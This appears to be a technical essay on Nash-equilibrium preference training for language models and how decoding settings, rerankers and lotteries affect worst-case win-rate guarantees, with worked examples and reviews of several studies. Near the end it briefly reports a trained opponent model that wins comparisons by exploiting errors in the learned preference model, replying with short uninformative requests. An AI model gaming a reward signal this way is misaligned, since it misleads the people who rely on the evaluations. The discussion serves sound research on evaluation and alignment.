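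The strength of the training penalty, τ, also affects how much decoding can change a model's output distribution. Calandriello and colleagues tried values of τ from 0.1 to 10, all far above the 0.008 that Munos and colleagues chose. At τ = 0.1, one extra percentage point of win rate multiplies a response's odds by only 1.1, compared with 3.5 at τ = 0.008. A model trained to the equilibrium at τ = 0.1 would therefore keep more of the reference policy's spread, so greedy decoding or a low temperature could shift more probability.

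## Does the loss matter when no opponent is playing?

The worst-case win rate is defined against an opponent, but a chatbot has none. A user asks a question, reads one answer and never sees the rival answer that would have beaten it. In the running example, greedy decoding's worst-case win rate of 0.358 comes from comparing y3 with y1, which no user does.

Consistent answers are also valuable because an operator can check them in advance, and two colleagues who ask the same question get the same advice. The preference model doesn't capture this value because it compares single responses, not whole policies.

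Greedy decoding doesn't necessarily lower average satisfaction either. Suppose three groups of equal size rank responses A, B and C in the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, and everyone gets utility 1 from their first choice, u from their second and 0 from their last. The equilibrium returns each response a third of the time, so everyone's average utility is (1 + u)/3. Always returning A gives the groups 1, 0 and u, and the average over the population is still (1 + u)/3.

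### What the opponent stands for

The opponent in the theorem can be any policy that the operator could have deployed instead. A worst-case win rate of 0.358 therefore means that a policy that always answers y1 would win 64% of comparisons with the current system. In the running example, 28% of people strictly prefer y1 to y3 and the other 72% are indifferent, so nobody would object to the switch. The 64% includes half of the indifferent people.

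Suppose the operator runs side-by-side tests and makes that switch. In the next test, y2 wins 72% of comparisons against y1, and in the one after that, y3 wins 64% against y2. After three apparent improvements, the operator is back at the original system. If the system returns the equilibrium mixture, no alternative can win more than half of comparisons on average, so the operator has no reason to start the cycle. The mixture therefore benefits anyone who keeps looking for improvements, even when there is no adversary.

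The guarantee applies to comparisons between responses, though, not to votes between policies. Suppose everyone in the running example votes once between the mixture and always answering y2, choosing whichever more often gives them the response they prefer. Type 1 people, 43% of the population, vote for y2 because the mixture sometimes gives them y1. Type 3 people, 28%, vote for the mixture because it sometimes gives them y3. Type 2 people are indifferent. The mixture therefore loses the vote 43% to 28%, even though it ties with y2 when responses are compared.

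Munos and colleagues also consider the mixture more aligned with the diversity of preferences than always returning one response, because each of the three responses in their example is one type of person's preferred option in a comparison. They add that the equilibrium changes smoothly as the population changes, whereas the reward-model solution jumps from y2 to y1 when type 1 falls below a third of the population. Greedy decoding reintroduces a jump, since it returns y3 when type 1 is slightly above a third and y1 or y2 when it is slightly below.

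With three equal groups, always returning A gives one group its last choice every time, while the mixture gives each group its last choice a third of the time. Average utility is the same, so the argument for the mixture here is that it spreads last choices evenly across the groups.

An operator could keep some of the value of consistency while still mixing by fixing the random seed for each user and prompt. Each person would then always get the same answer to the same prompt, though different people could get different answers. If the seeds are unrelated to people's preferences, the win rate over the whole population is still that of the mixture. The two colleagues could still get different advice, however. For an exact unpenalized equilibrium, the conflict between consistency and mixing arises only on prompts without a Condorcet winner.

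### Before and after the draw

The equilibrium guarantee holds before the model draws a response, but it doesn't cover the individual response a person then receives. In the running example, if the model draws y1 from the mixture, 72% of comparisons favor y2 over y1.

To measure this, we can take each response's win rate against its own strongest rival and average over the model's draws. For the exact equilibrium, this average is

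0.283 × 0.283 + 0.283 × 0.358 + 0.433 × 0.358 = 0.337

The figure for greedy decoding is 0.358 both before and after the draw. Greedy decoding is slightly better than the equilibrium here by the standard for a single answer.

The guarantee that holds before a response is drawn is more useful to an operator than to an individual user. If 1,000 people send the same prompt and each gets a fresh draw, the mixture's win rate against a fixed alternative will usually be within about three percentage points of its expected value, which is at least one half. With greedy decoding, the win rate against y1 will be near 36%. For one person asking once, the mixture guarantees only that the odds before the draw are at least even.

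### Games that penalize bad outcomes

Averages can also hide how a policy's wins and losses are distributed. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* proposes risk-sensitive preference games, which replace a response's average win rate with a measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes, such as conditional value at risk (CVaR) or entropic risk. CVaR averages only the worst cases, such as the worst quarter, while entropic risk counts every case but weights the worse ones more heavily.

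In the main version of the game, the cases are the opponent's possible responses. The equilibrium has the same form as the regularized equilibrium, with the risk measure R in place of the average:

π(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp( R[ P(y ≻ y″) ] / τ ), where y″ is drawn from π

All three responses in the running example have an average win rate of 0.5 against the exact equilibrium. Over the worst quarter of the opponent's draws, the average is 0.283 for y1 and 0.358 for both y2 and y3, so y2 and y3 have an advantage in the risk-sensitive game. With a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, solving the new condition gives a mixture of about (0.143, 0.302, 0.555). The table compares this mixture with the other policies, and all its figures are calculated.

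| Policy | Worst-case win rate before the draw | Average worst case after the draw |
|---|---|---|
| Exact equilibrium | 0.500 | 0.337 |
| Regularized equilibrium, τ = 0.1 | 0.488 | 0.338 |
| Risk-sensitive equilibrium, worst quarter, τ = 0.1 | 0.477 | 0.348 |
| Greedy decoding from any of the three | 0.358 | 0.358 |

The risk-sensitive policy has a slightly weaker guarantee before the draw and a slightly stronger one after it. If the game counted only the worst case, each response's score would be its win rate against the strongest rival the opponent ever returns, which is the standard that applies after the draw.

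*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* argues that ordinary NLHF cannot distinguish a broadly acceptable response from one that some people love and others hate. The main version of the new game does not fix this, because P(y ≻ y″) averages over people before the risk measure is applied. The general framework can also apply a risk measure across groups of people.

The experiments used versions of one language model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset labeled for both helpfulness and harm. A response won a comparison only if a language-model judge preferred it and a separate model rated it safer. The opponents were three other small models and the starting model at five temperature settings. On the worst 12.5% of randomly chosen prompts, the best risk-sensitive model won 37.1% of comparisons, against 27.1% for the same method without the risk adjustment.

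This is weak evidence of an improvement. Each test set had only 100 prompts, so the worst 12.5% is about a dozen, and the error margins of 9.5 and 12.3 points overlap. The gains on the other three sets were 2.8 to 6.5 points. On the worst quarter of prompts, the other four risk-sensitive models gained 0.2 to 2.0 points on average, and each did worse than the unadjusted model on at least one set. The tests also measured the risk from bad prompts, not the main game's risk of bad draws by the opponent.

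Scores varied three to five times less from response to response for the risk-sensitive models than for the starting model or EGPO, a Nash-type method without risk adjustment. Changing the decoder would probably affect the risk-sensitive models less if their responses are also more alike, but responses with similar scores can still give different answers.

### Groups that the average leaves behind

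An intact equilibrium can serve particular groups badly. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies lotteries over models, where the system picks a model at random to answer each user. Its example has three models and two language groups. English speakers prefer model 1 to both others and model 2 to model 3, each time by 80% to 20%. Spanish speakers' preferences form a cycle with majorities of the same size, in which model 1 beats model 2, model 2 beats model 3 and model 3 beats model 1.

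If English speakers are 51% of users, model 1 is the Condorcet winner in the pooled population, and the maximal lottery always picks it. Spanish speakers then get a model that loses 80% of their comparisons with model 3. This happens even when the decoder samples faithfully from the equilibrium.

Khalaf and colleagues propose robust lotteries, which maximize the worst-case win rate over both opponents and a range of possible population shares. If the shares can take any value, the robust lottery in this example picks model 1 two thirds of the time and model 2 one third. Its worst-case win rate is 0.4 in each group, compared with 0.5 for English speakers and 0.2 for Spanish speakers under the maximal lottery. No lottery can guarantee both groups 0.5 in this example. Model 2 gets some probability, even though both groups prefer model 1 to it, because it does well against model 3 among Spanish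 speakers.

The robust lottery was tested on 37,109 votes from LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers to their own prompts. The votes covered 23 models and prompts in English, Polish, Russian and Chinese. The maximal lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust lottery spread it over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. On votes held out from the calculation, the robust lottery had a higher win rate than the maximal lottery in the worst-served groups and a modestly lower one in the best-served groups. It also cut the gap between win rates on the original and held-out votes from about 6% to 2%.

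The evidence on how much the language groups disagree is more limited. For the five most disputed pairs of models, two randomly chosen groups had opposite majorities 42% to 47% of the time, but some of these majorities are based on very few votes. Only five votes on the most disputed pair, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Opus 4, came from Chinese-language prompts.

A Nash-trained model can also handle language differences more easily than a lottery over models can. NLHF treats every prompt as a separate game, so a Polish prompt can have its own equilibrium based on the preferences of people who write in Polish. The problem remains for groups that the prompt does not reveal. Khalaf and colleagues found a similar trade-off on HUMAINE, another set of votes between models, when they grouped people by ethnicity. These results are about choosing a model across many prompts, and do not show how often the equilibrium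 for a single prompt fails a group.

### Why sampling is not proportional representation

The equilibrium's probabilities need not match population shares, so sampling at T = 1 may not represent opinions in proportion to how many people hold them. In Munos and colleagues' example, Type 1 people make up 43% of the population, but the response they favor, y2, has a probability of only 28%. Type 3 people make up 28%, and the response they favor, y3, has a probability of 43%.

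*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) proposes a different target, preference matching. If people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with scores r, the policy should be

π(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(r(y′))

If 51% of people prefer one response and 49% prefer the other, this policy returns them 51% and 49% of the time, respectively. The unpenalized equilibrium always returns the majority's choice. With more than two responses, it always returns the one with the highest score, which is the Condorcet winner.

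Changing the payoff does not solve this. Shi and colleagues consider games in which the payoff for response y_i against y_j is f(π(y_i)/π(y_j)), where π is the target policy and f is any smooth function, and the payoff for any response against itself is a constant C. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this form covers every smooth function of the preference probabilities. They prove that no single choice of f and C makes the target the only equilibrium for every target and every number of responses n.

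A short calculation shows why. For the target to be the only equilibrium, it must earn the same payoff against every fixed response. If this holds for all targets, f must have the form

f(x) = a + b · log x + c/x

Substituting this into the condition gives b = 0 and C = a − (n − 1)c. Since none of these constants may depend on n, c must also be zero. All payoffs are then equal, so every policy is an equilibrium. If the payoffs may depend on n, preference matching is possible with a = 0, c = −1 and C = n − 1. But n is the number of possible responses, which is enormous and unknown for a language model.

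The theorem covers games without a penalty. Adding a penalty gives minority responses some probability, but not the right amount. With two responses and a uniform reference, the regularized equilibrium turns a 51–49 split into about 78–22 at τ = 0.008. Matching the 51–49 split would take τ = 0.25 and matching a 90–10 split would take τ = 0.18, so no single value of τ does both.

The reference policy adds its own bias. Under RLHF with τ = 1, a model trained with a uniform reference would match the preferences of a Bradley-Terry population exactly. If 51% of people prefer one response but the reference favors the other by 99 to 1, the model returns the more popular response only about 1% of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* calls the extreme form of this bias "preference collapse". It finds that the bias remains if the KL penalty is replaced with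 any other f-divergence, one of a broad family of measures of difference between distributions. In its tests on Llama-2-7B, the reward model's preferences between pairs of responses were much less lopsided than the reference model's probabilities.

Shi and colleagues note that a modified form of RLHF can achieve preference matching, but returning responses in proportion to preferences lowers the win rate. With two responses, the matching policy's worst-case win rate is lowest, at 0.4375, when preferences split 75–25. With many responses it can be far lower. If one response beats each of 1,000 others by ten to one, the matching policy returns it only 1% of the time and wins about 9.5% of comparisons against an opponent that always returns it.

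## How can a guarantee be made to cover the deployed sampler?

The most direct remedy is to deploy the trained policy π unchanged. The operator samples every token at T = 1, without truncation or reranking, under a system prompt that training covered. The deployed sampler q then equals π, so any guarantee that training achieved for π also holds for q.

Sampling without truncation lowers quality somewhat, because it leaves in the occasional garbled response that truncation would remove. The loss may be small for a strong model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, gives a score of 93.1% on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition at a temperature of 1.0. That model had no Nash-type training and the test measured accuracy, but a temperature of 1 evidently doesn't have to ruin long answers.

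Randomness also makes answers harder to reproduce. Pásztor and colleagues argue that the randomness of a Nash equilibrium can be undesirable where consistency and reliability are critical. An operator who records the random seed can at least regenerate any answer later.

Even at matching settings, q may differ slightly from π. Large training runs often use one program to generate text and another to compute gradients, and the two give the same tokens different probabilities. Killian (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, models the difference as a shift in each token's log-odds whose distribution hardly depends on the model's confidence. A shift of ε changes a probability p by about ε · p(1 − p), so probabilities near 1/2 change most. For 100 independent two-way choices with p = 1/2 and ε = 0.01 (an invented value), the general bound allows a total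 variation distance of 0.22, but the actual distance is about 0.02. *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (2026) proposes that training aim to improve the generating program's policy, since that is the policy users get.

### Training for a known decoder

An operator who wants to keep a decoder can train the policy for it. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, treat decoding as a map from one distribution over responses to another, like the map D used here. Their inference-time win rate compares D(π) with D(μ), the reference policy passed through the same decoder. A reward model r decides each comparison, and training maximizes

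win rate of D(π) against D(μ) − τ · KL(π, μ)

They prove that the best policy also solves an ordinary RLHF problem with a transformed reward R. If D is differentiable, the policy and the reward must satisfy two equations together:

π(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp( R(y)/τ )

R(y) = Σ_z C(z) · ∂q(z)/∂π(y)

Here q = D(π), and C(z) is the probability that response z outscores a decoded response from the reference policy. R(y) measures how much the decoded win rate rises when the policy makes y slightly more likely. Without a decoder, raising π(y) raises only q(y), so R(y) is simply C(y). Greedy decoding violates the differentiability assumption because, as π changes, its output stays the same until two responses tie and then jumps.

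Solving these equations directly would require a sum over all possible responses, and alternating between them might not reach the best policy. Balashankar and colleagues therefore use an approximation with three steps:

1. Calibrate the reward. For each training prompt, they draw 100 responses from the reference policy and replace a response's raw score with the share of these that it outscores.
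2. Transform the calibrated reward with a function chosen for the decoder.
3. Run ordinary RLHF on the result.

With 100 draws, there is a 95% probability that all the calibrated rewards for a prompt are within 0.14 of their true values. Calibration also makes it easier to choose a function. For best-of-n with continuous scores, it makes the inference-time win rate and the KL divergence independent of the reward model and reference policy, so developers can compare functions on a toy model.

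For best-of-4, transforming the calibrated reward u into e^(10u) works well. Moving a response from the 50th to the 60th percentile adds 255 to its transformed reward, while moving it from the 90th to the 100th adds about 13,900. This suits a reranker that discards three of every four drafts, because one excellent draft matters more than a better average.

Balashankar and colleagues trained PaLM-2 S models and used a larger PaLM-2 model as the judge. Their method's best-of-4 win rate was higher than the best competing method's by up to 3% on a helpfulness dataset and up to 8% on summaries. When an attacker picks the most harmful of several responses, the corresponding win rate was up to 5% higher. These are the largest gains across different penalty strengths. The judge agreed with human preference labels only 76% to 78% of the time.

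None of this gives a worst-case guarantee. The only opponent is the decoded reference policy, and a single score decides every comparison, so preferences cannot cycle. Replacing the score with the running example's preference probabilities would allow a cycle, but the opponent would still be fixed. With a uniform reference, a negligible penalty and no decoder, the best policy would then always answer y2, the Borda winner, whose worst-case win rate is 0.358.

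### A game played through the decoder

To cover every opponent, both players' policies have to pass through the decoder:

max over π of [ min over π′ of P( D(π) ≻ D(π′) ) ]

This game's main properties follow from the definitions, although InfAlign does not pose the game itself. If some policy π satisfies D(π) = π*, where π* is the equilibrium of the original game, then deploying π with that decoder gives a worst-case win rate of 1/2. The guarantee therefore depends on which distributions the decoder can produce. The table shows these distributions, calculated for the running example with temperature applied to whole responses.

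| Decoder | Best policy to train (y1, y2, y3) | Worst-case win rate after decoding |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.283, 0.283, 0.433) | 0.500 |
| Temperature 0.5 | (0.309, 0.309, 0.382) | 0.500 |
| Best-of-4, scorer ranks y1, y2, y3 | (0.080, 0.109, 0.811) | 0.500 |
| Greedy | Any with y2 or y3 most likely | 0.358 |

For a temperature of 0.5, the developer trains a flatter policy, which the decoder sharpens into the equilibrium. For best-of-4, the developer trains a policy that rarely returns y1, because the reranker picks y1 whenever it appears among the four samples. The guarantee then applies to the policy and decoder together, so an operator who later switched the reranker off would deploy a policy with a worst-case win rate of 0.409.

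A sampler with top-p truncation can also produce the exact equilibrium if the policy can assign probability to other responses. At p = 0.7, for example, the policy can give the three answers 71% of its probability, in equilibrium proportions, and split the remaining 29% equally between two useless responses. At 14.5% each, the useless responses are less likely than any of the three answers, so truncation removes both and rescaling restores the equilibrium. If only the three answers were available, no policy could achieve this at p = 0.7.

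Greedy decoding leaves only pure strategies. Whatever the policy, D(π) puts all its probability on one response, so the best achievable worst-case win rate is

max over y of [ min over y′ of P(y ≻ y′) ]

The best worst-case win rate a greedy decoder can have is 1/2 only if there is a response that no other response beats. Forcing the opponent to decode greedily too doesn't help, because a win rate is an average over the opponent's responses, so some single response always does at least as well as the mixture. Training can make a greedy decoder return the least beatable response, but if every response loses to another, no training can guarantee it a win rate of at least 1/2.

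### Applying truncation in training

DeepSeek's developers already use top-p in training, though for a different purpose. They train with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *DeepSeek-V3.2* explains that top-p keeps extremely unlikely tokens out of the training data but creates a mismatch. GRPO divides each token's probability under the current policy by its probability under the older policy that generated it. If the older policy sampled with top-p and the current policy's probabilities cover the whole vocabulary, the two distributions cover different sets of tokens.

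Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. Top-p truncation at p = 0.9 removes the last one, so the sampler draws the first with probability 0.60/0.95 = 0.632. Even if the model has not changed since sampling, the ratio of its untruncated probability for that token to the sampler's probability is 0.60/0.632 = 0.95 instead of 1. Multiplied over 100 such tokens, this error would make the response look 0.6% as likely as before, even though the model is the same.

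The developers call their fix Keep Sampling Mask. It records which tokens remained after truncation at each step and applies the same restriction when computing the current policy's probabilities, which makes the ratio in the example exactly 1. They report that combining top-p sampling with these masks preserves language consistency during training.

GRPO as used here maximizes scalar rewards, and adding the masks does not turn it into a game against an opponent. A Nash-type method could use the same masks to define its loss on the truncated sampler. In online IPO, for example, the pairs and the probabilities in the loss would both come from the distribution that users receive at the same p. However, a masked token gets no direct update from that step. If truncation removes an answer that the equilibrium requires, training can restore it only indirectly, for instance by lowering the probabilities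 of the tokens that survived.

### Stackelberg learning

Stackelberg learning allows for the possibility that the system may have to commit to one answer. It is named after a type of game in which one player, the leader, moves before the other, the follower. In the version by Pásztor and colleagues, the leader writes a response y, and the follower sees y before writing its own response y′. Without penalties, the leader's best strategy is to choose the response whose win rate against its strongest rival is highest. Greedy decoding poses the same problem.

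Pásztor and colleagues show that the unpenalized game always has a solution in which neither player randomizes. Greedy decoding, low temperature and top-p leave the leader's policy in such a solution unchanged, but its guarantee is weaker than a Nash equilibrium's. In the running example, the leader answers y2 or y3, with a worst-case win rate of 0.358. With positive penalties, the solution is unique, but both players randomize again, so a decoder can still change what users receive.

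The follower provides a second answer. If the leader returns y3, the follower replies with y1, which beats y3 in 64% of comparisons. But y1's worst-case win rate is only 0.283, so the revised answer improves on the draft but is easier for some other response to beat.

Revision is more useful to someone who keeps asking for alternatives. In the earlier example with three equal groups, each revision moves one step around the cycle, so the user has a 67% chance of seeing their favorite within two answers and is certain to see it within three. With independent draws from the equilibrium, those chances are 56% and 70%.

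In experiments starting from Qwen2.5-0.5B, the leader's answers won 73.4% of comparisons with the original model and the follower's won 80.0%, as judged by the preference model used in training. The follower's revisions beat the leader's drafts 60.5% of the time. When Pásztor and colleagues asked the Nash-MD-PG model to revise its own drafts, the revisions won only 49.3% of the time, so the improvement seems to come from training the model to revise, not from the extra instruction.

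The leader did worse against Nash-MD-PG at larger model sizes. The two roughly tied when both started from the 0.5-billion-parameter model, but the leader won only 37.7% of comparisons at 1.5 billion parameters and 36.2% at 3 billion. Pásztor and colleagues suggest that giving the follower less weight in training could narrow the gap. As trained, these larger leaders would be a poor choice for an operator who wanted a single dependable answer, although losing to one opponent does not establish which model has the better worst case.

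### A lottery over sampled candidates

A system can compute an equilibrium after generating its candidate answers, instead of training the policy for a decoder. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) proposes a method for this called Best-of-Nash. The system draws n candidates and uses a preference model to estimate the win probability for every pair. It then solves a linear program to find the mixture of candidates that maximizes the lowest win rate against any candidate, and returns a random draw from that mixture. With 64 candidates, this takes 2,016 comparisons.

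The candidates' frequencies stop mattering once every important answer is in the batch. In the running example, sampling whole responses at T = 0.5 lowers the worst-case win rate to 0.474. But 97% of 16-draft batches sampled this way contain all three answers, and in those batches the lottery restores the exact equilibrium. The worst-case win rate over all batches is 0.498. With too few drafts, a lottery can slightly lower the worst-case win rate. Four drafts from the exact equilibrium contain all three answers only 42% of the time, and the lottery lowers the rate from 0.500 to 0.484. Best-of-4 with the fixed ranking in the table above would lower it to 0.345 for the same policy.

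*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses pairwise judgments in a more common way: it shuffles the candidates, compares them one after another and keeps the current winner. As in the earlier knockout between one draft of each answer, the draft compared last always wins, so the shuffle makes each answer equally likely to be chosen. The lottery instead gives y3 its larger equilibrium share.

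Hosseini and colleagues prove a bound for Best-of-Nash in terms of two quantities. One is ε, the root-mean-square error of the preference model on pairs of drafts. The other is a coverage constant C, which works out to one divided by the probability of the least likely response under the drafting policy. If n is at least 4 · log(2/ε) · C, then

exploitability gap ≤ 1.5 · ε · C

Their theorem bounds the duality gap, which is twice as large. In the running example, C is 3.5 for drafts drawn from the equilibrium. With ε = 0.01, 75 drafts guarantee a worst-case win rate of at least 0.447.

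The bound is useless for long texts, because a response of 100 tokens, each with probability 1/2, already makes C at least 10^30. Applying the theorem to groups of interchangeable answers helps, but if the rarest group has a probability of 0.01, the bound still implies nothing unless ε is below 0.0033.

Better sampling could not remove this dependence on ε and C. Hosseini and colleagues construct cases in which the learned preference model slightly favors y1 over every other response, while the true preferences might favor either y1 or y2. No algorithm with access only to the learned model can determine which, and even splitting the probability equally between the two leaves a gap proportional to ε · C.

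The experiments used 64 drafts from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had no preference training. With a language model as judge, Best-of-Nash raised the model's win rate against reference answers from 62.9% to 73.5% on summaries, from 44.1% to 68.8% on HelpSteer2 and from 23.9% to 48.8% on UltraFeedback. Each test used only 100 prompts, so the standard errors could be as large as five points. The gains on HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback are much larger than that. But each prompt had one fixed opponent, so the results do not measure performance against a worst-case opponent.

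On questions with a correct answer, the lottery may rarely need to randomize. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) found that language-model judges' preferences were transitive on 89% to 98% of triples of candidate solutions, in tests that included mathematics and chess. If preferences are transitive across a whole batch, the batch has a Condorcet winner, which the lottery always returns.

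### Testing the deployed sampler

A guarantee for a real system also needs a test, and the natural one is to look for an opponent that beats the system. The tester freezes the complete system, including its prompts, decoding settings and any reranker. For each test prompt, the tester then searches for the response y′ that wins most often against fresh answers from q. The opponent needs only one response per prompt because no mixture of responses does better, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues write the opponent in their training objective this way. The search is easier than training toward an equilibrium because q stays fixed. The average preference for y′ over samples from q is an ordinary reward, so a standard RLHF method could train the opponent.

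As in a tournament, the system's win rate against this opponent is only an upper bound on its worst-case win rate, since a stronger opponent may exist. For the same reason, a search that finds only an opponent winning 51% of the time is weak evidence that no stronger one exists. The tester can find the exact worst case only when a prompt has few enough possible answers to check every one, as with the three colors in Maura-Rivero and colleagues' experiment.

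Standard benchmark opponents are a poor substitute for this search. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) compared several Nash-type methods and found that MPO did worse than Nash-MD against the reference policy but consistently beat Nash-MD in direct comparisons. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* constructs adversarial opponents, but uses them during training to explore parts of the game that the data cover poorly. No published study seems to train an opponent to test a finished Nash-trained model.

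The search can produce false alarms. Suppose a tester compares each of 100 candidate responses with 25 samples from q, and all of them actually tie with the system. The best candidate will appear to win about 75% of the time by luck. The tester therefore has to measure the chosen candidate again on new samples. If the candidate then wins 60% of 400 comparisons, its true win rate is probably at least 56%, so the system's worst-case win rate is probably at most about 0.44.

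The opponent must also not see the answer it is trying to beat. In the running example, an opponent that saw it could win 66% of comparisons even against the exact equilibrium. Pásztor and colleagues' follower won 60.0% of comparisons when revising Nash-MD-PG's drafts, but because it saw those drafts, this result is not evidence about Nash-MD-PG's worst-case win rate.

An opponent trained against a learned preference model may win by exploiting the model's errors rather than by giving better answers. One of Pásztor and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter models won 85% of comparisons with the original model by answering every prompt with a short, uninformative request for more detail. Such an opponent gives a valid bound under the learned preferences but not under human preferences. Human raters should therefore judge the final comparisons.

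Each change to the decoder requires a new search. In the running example, testing the T = 2 system only against y1, the strongest opponent at T = 0.5, would give a win rate of 0.513 and miss the weakness.
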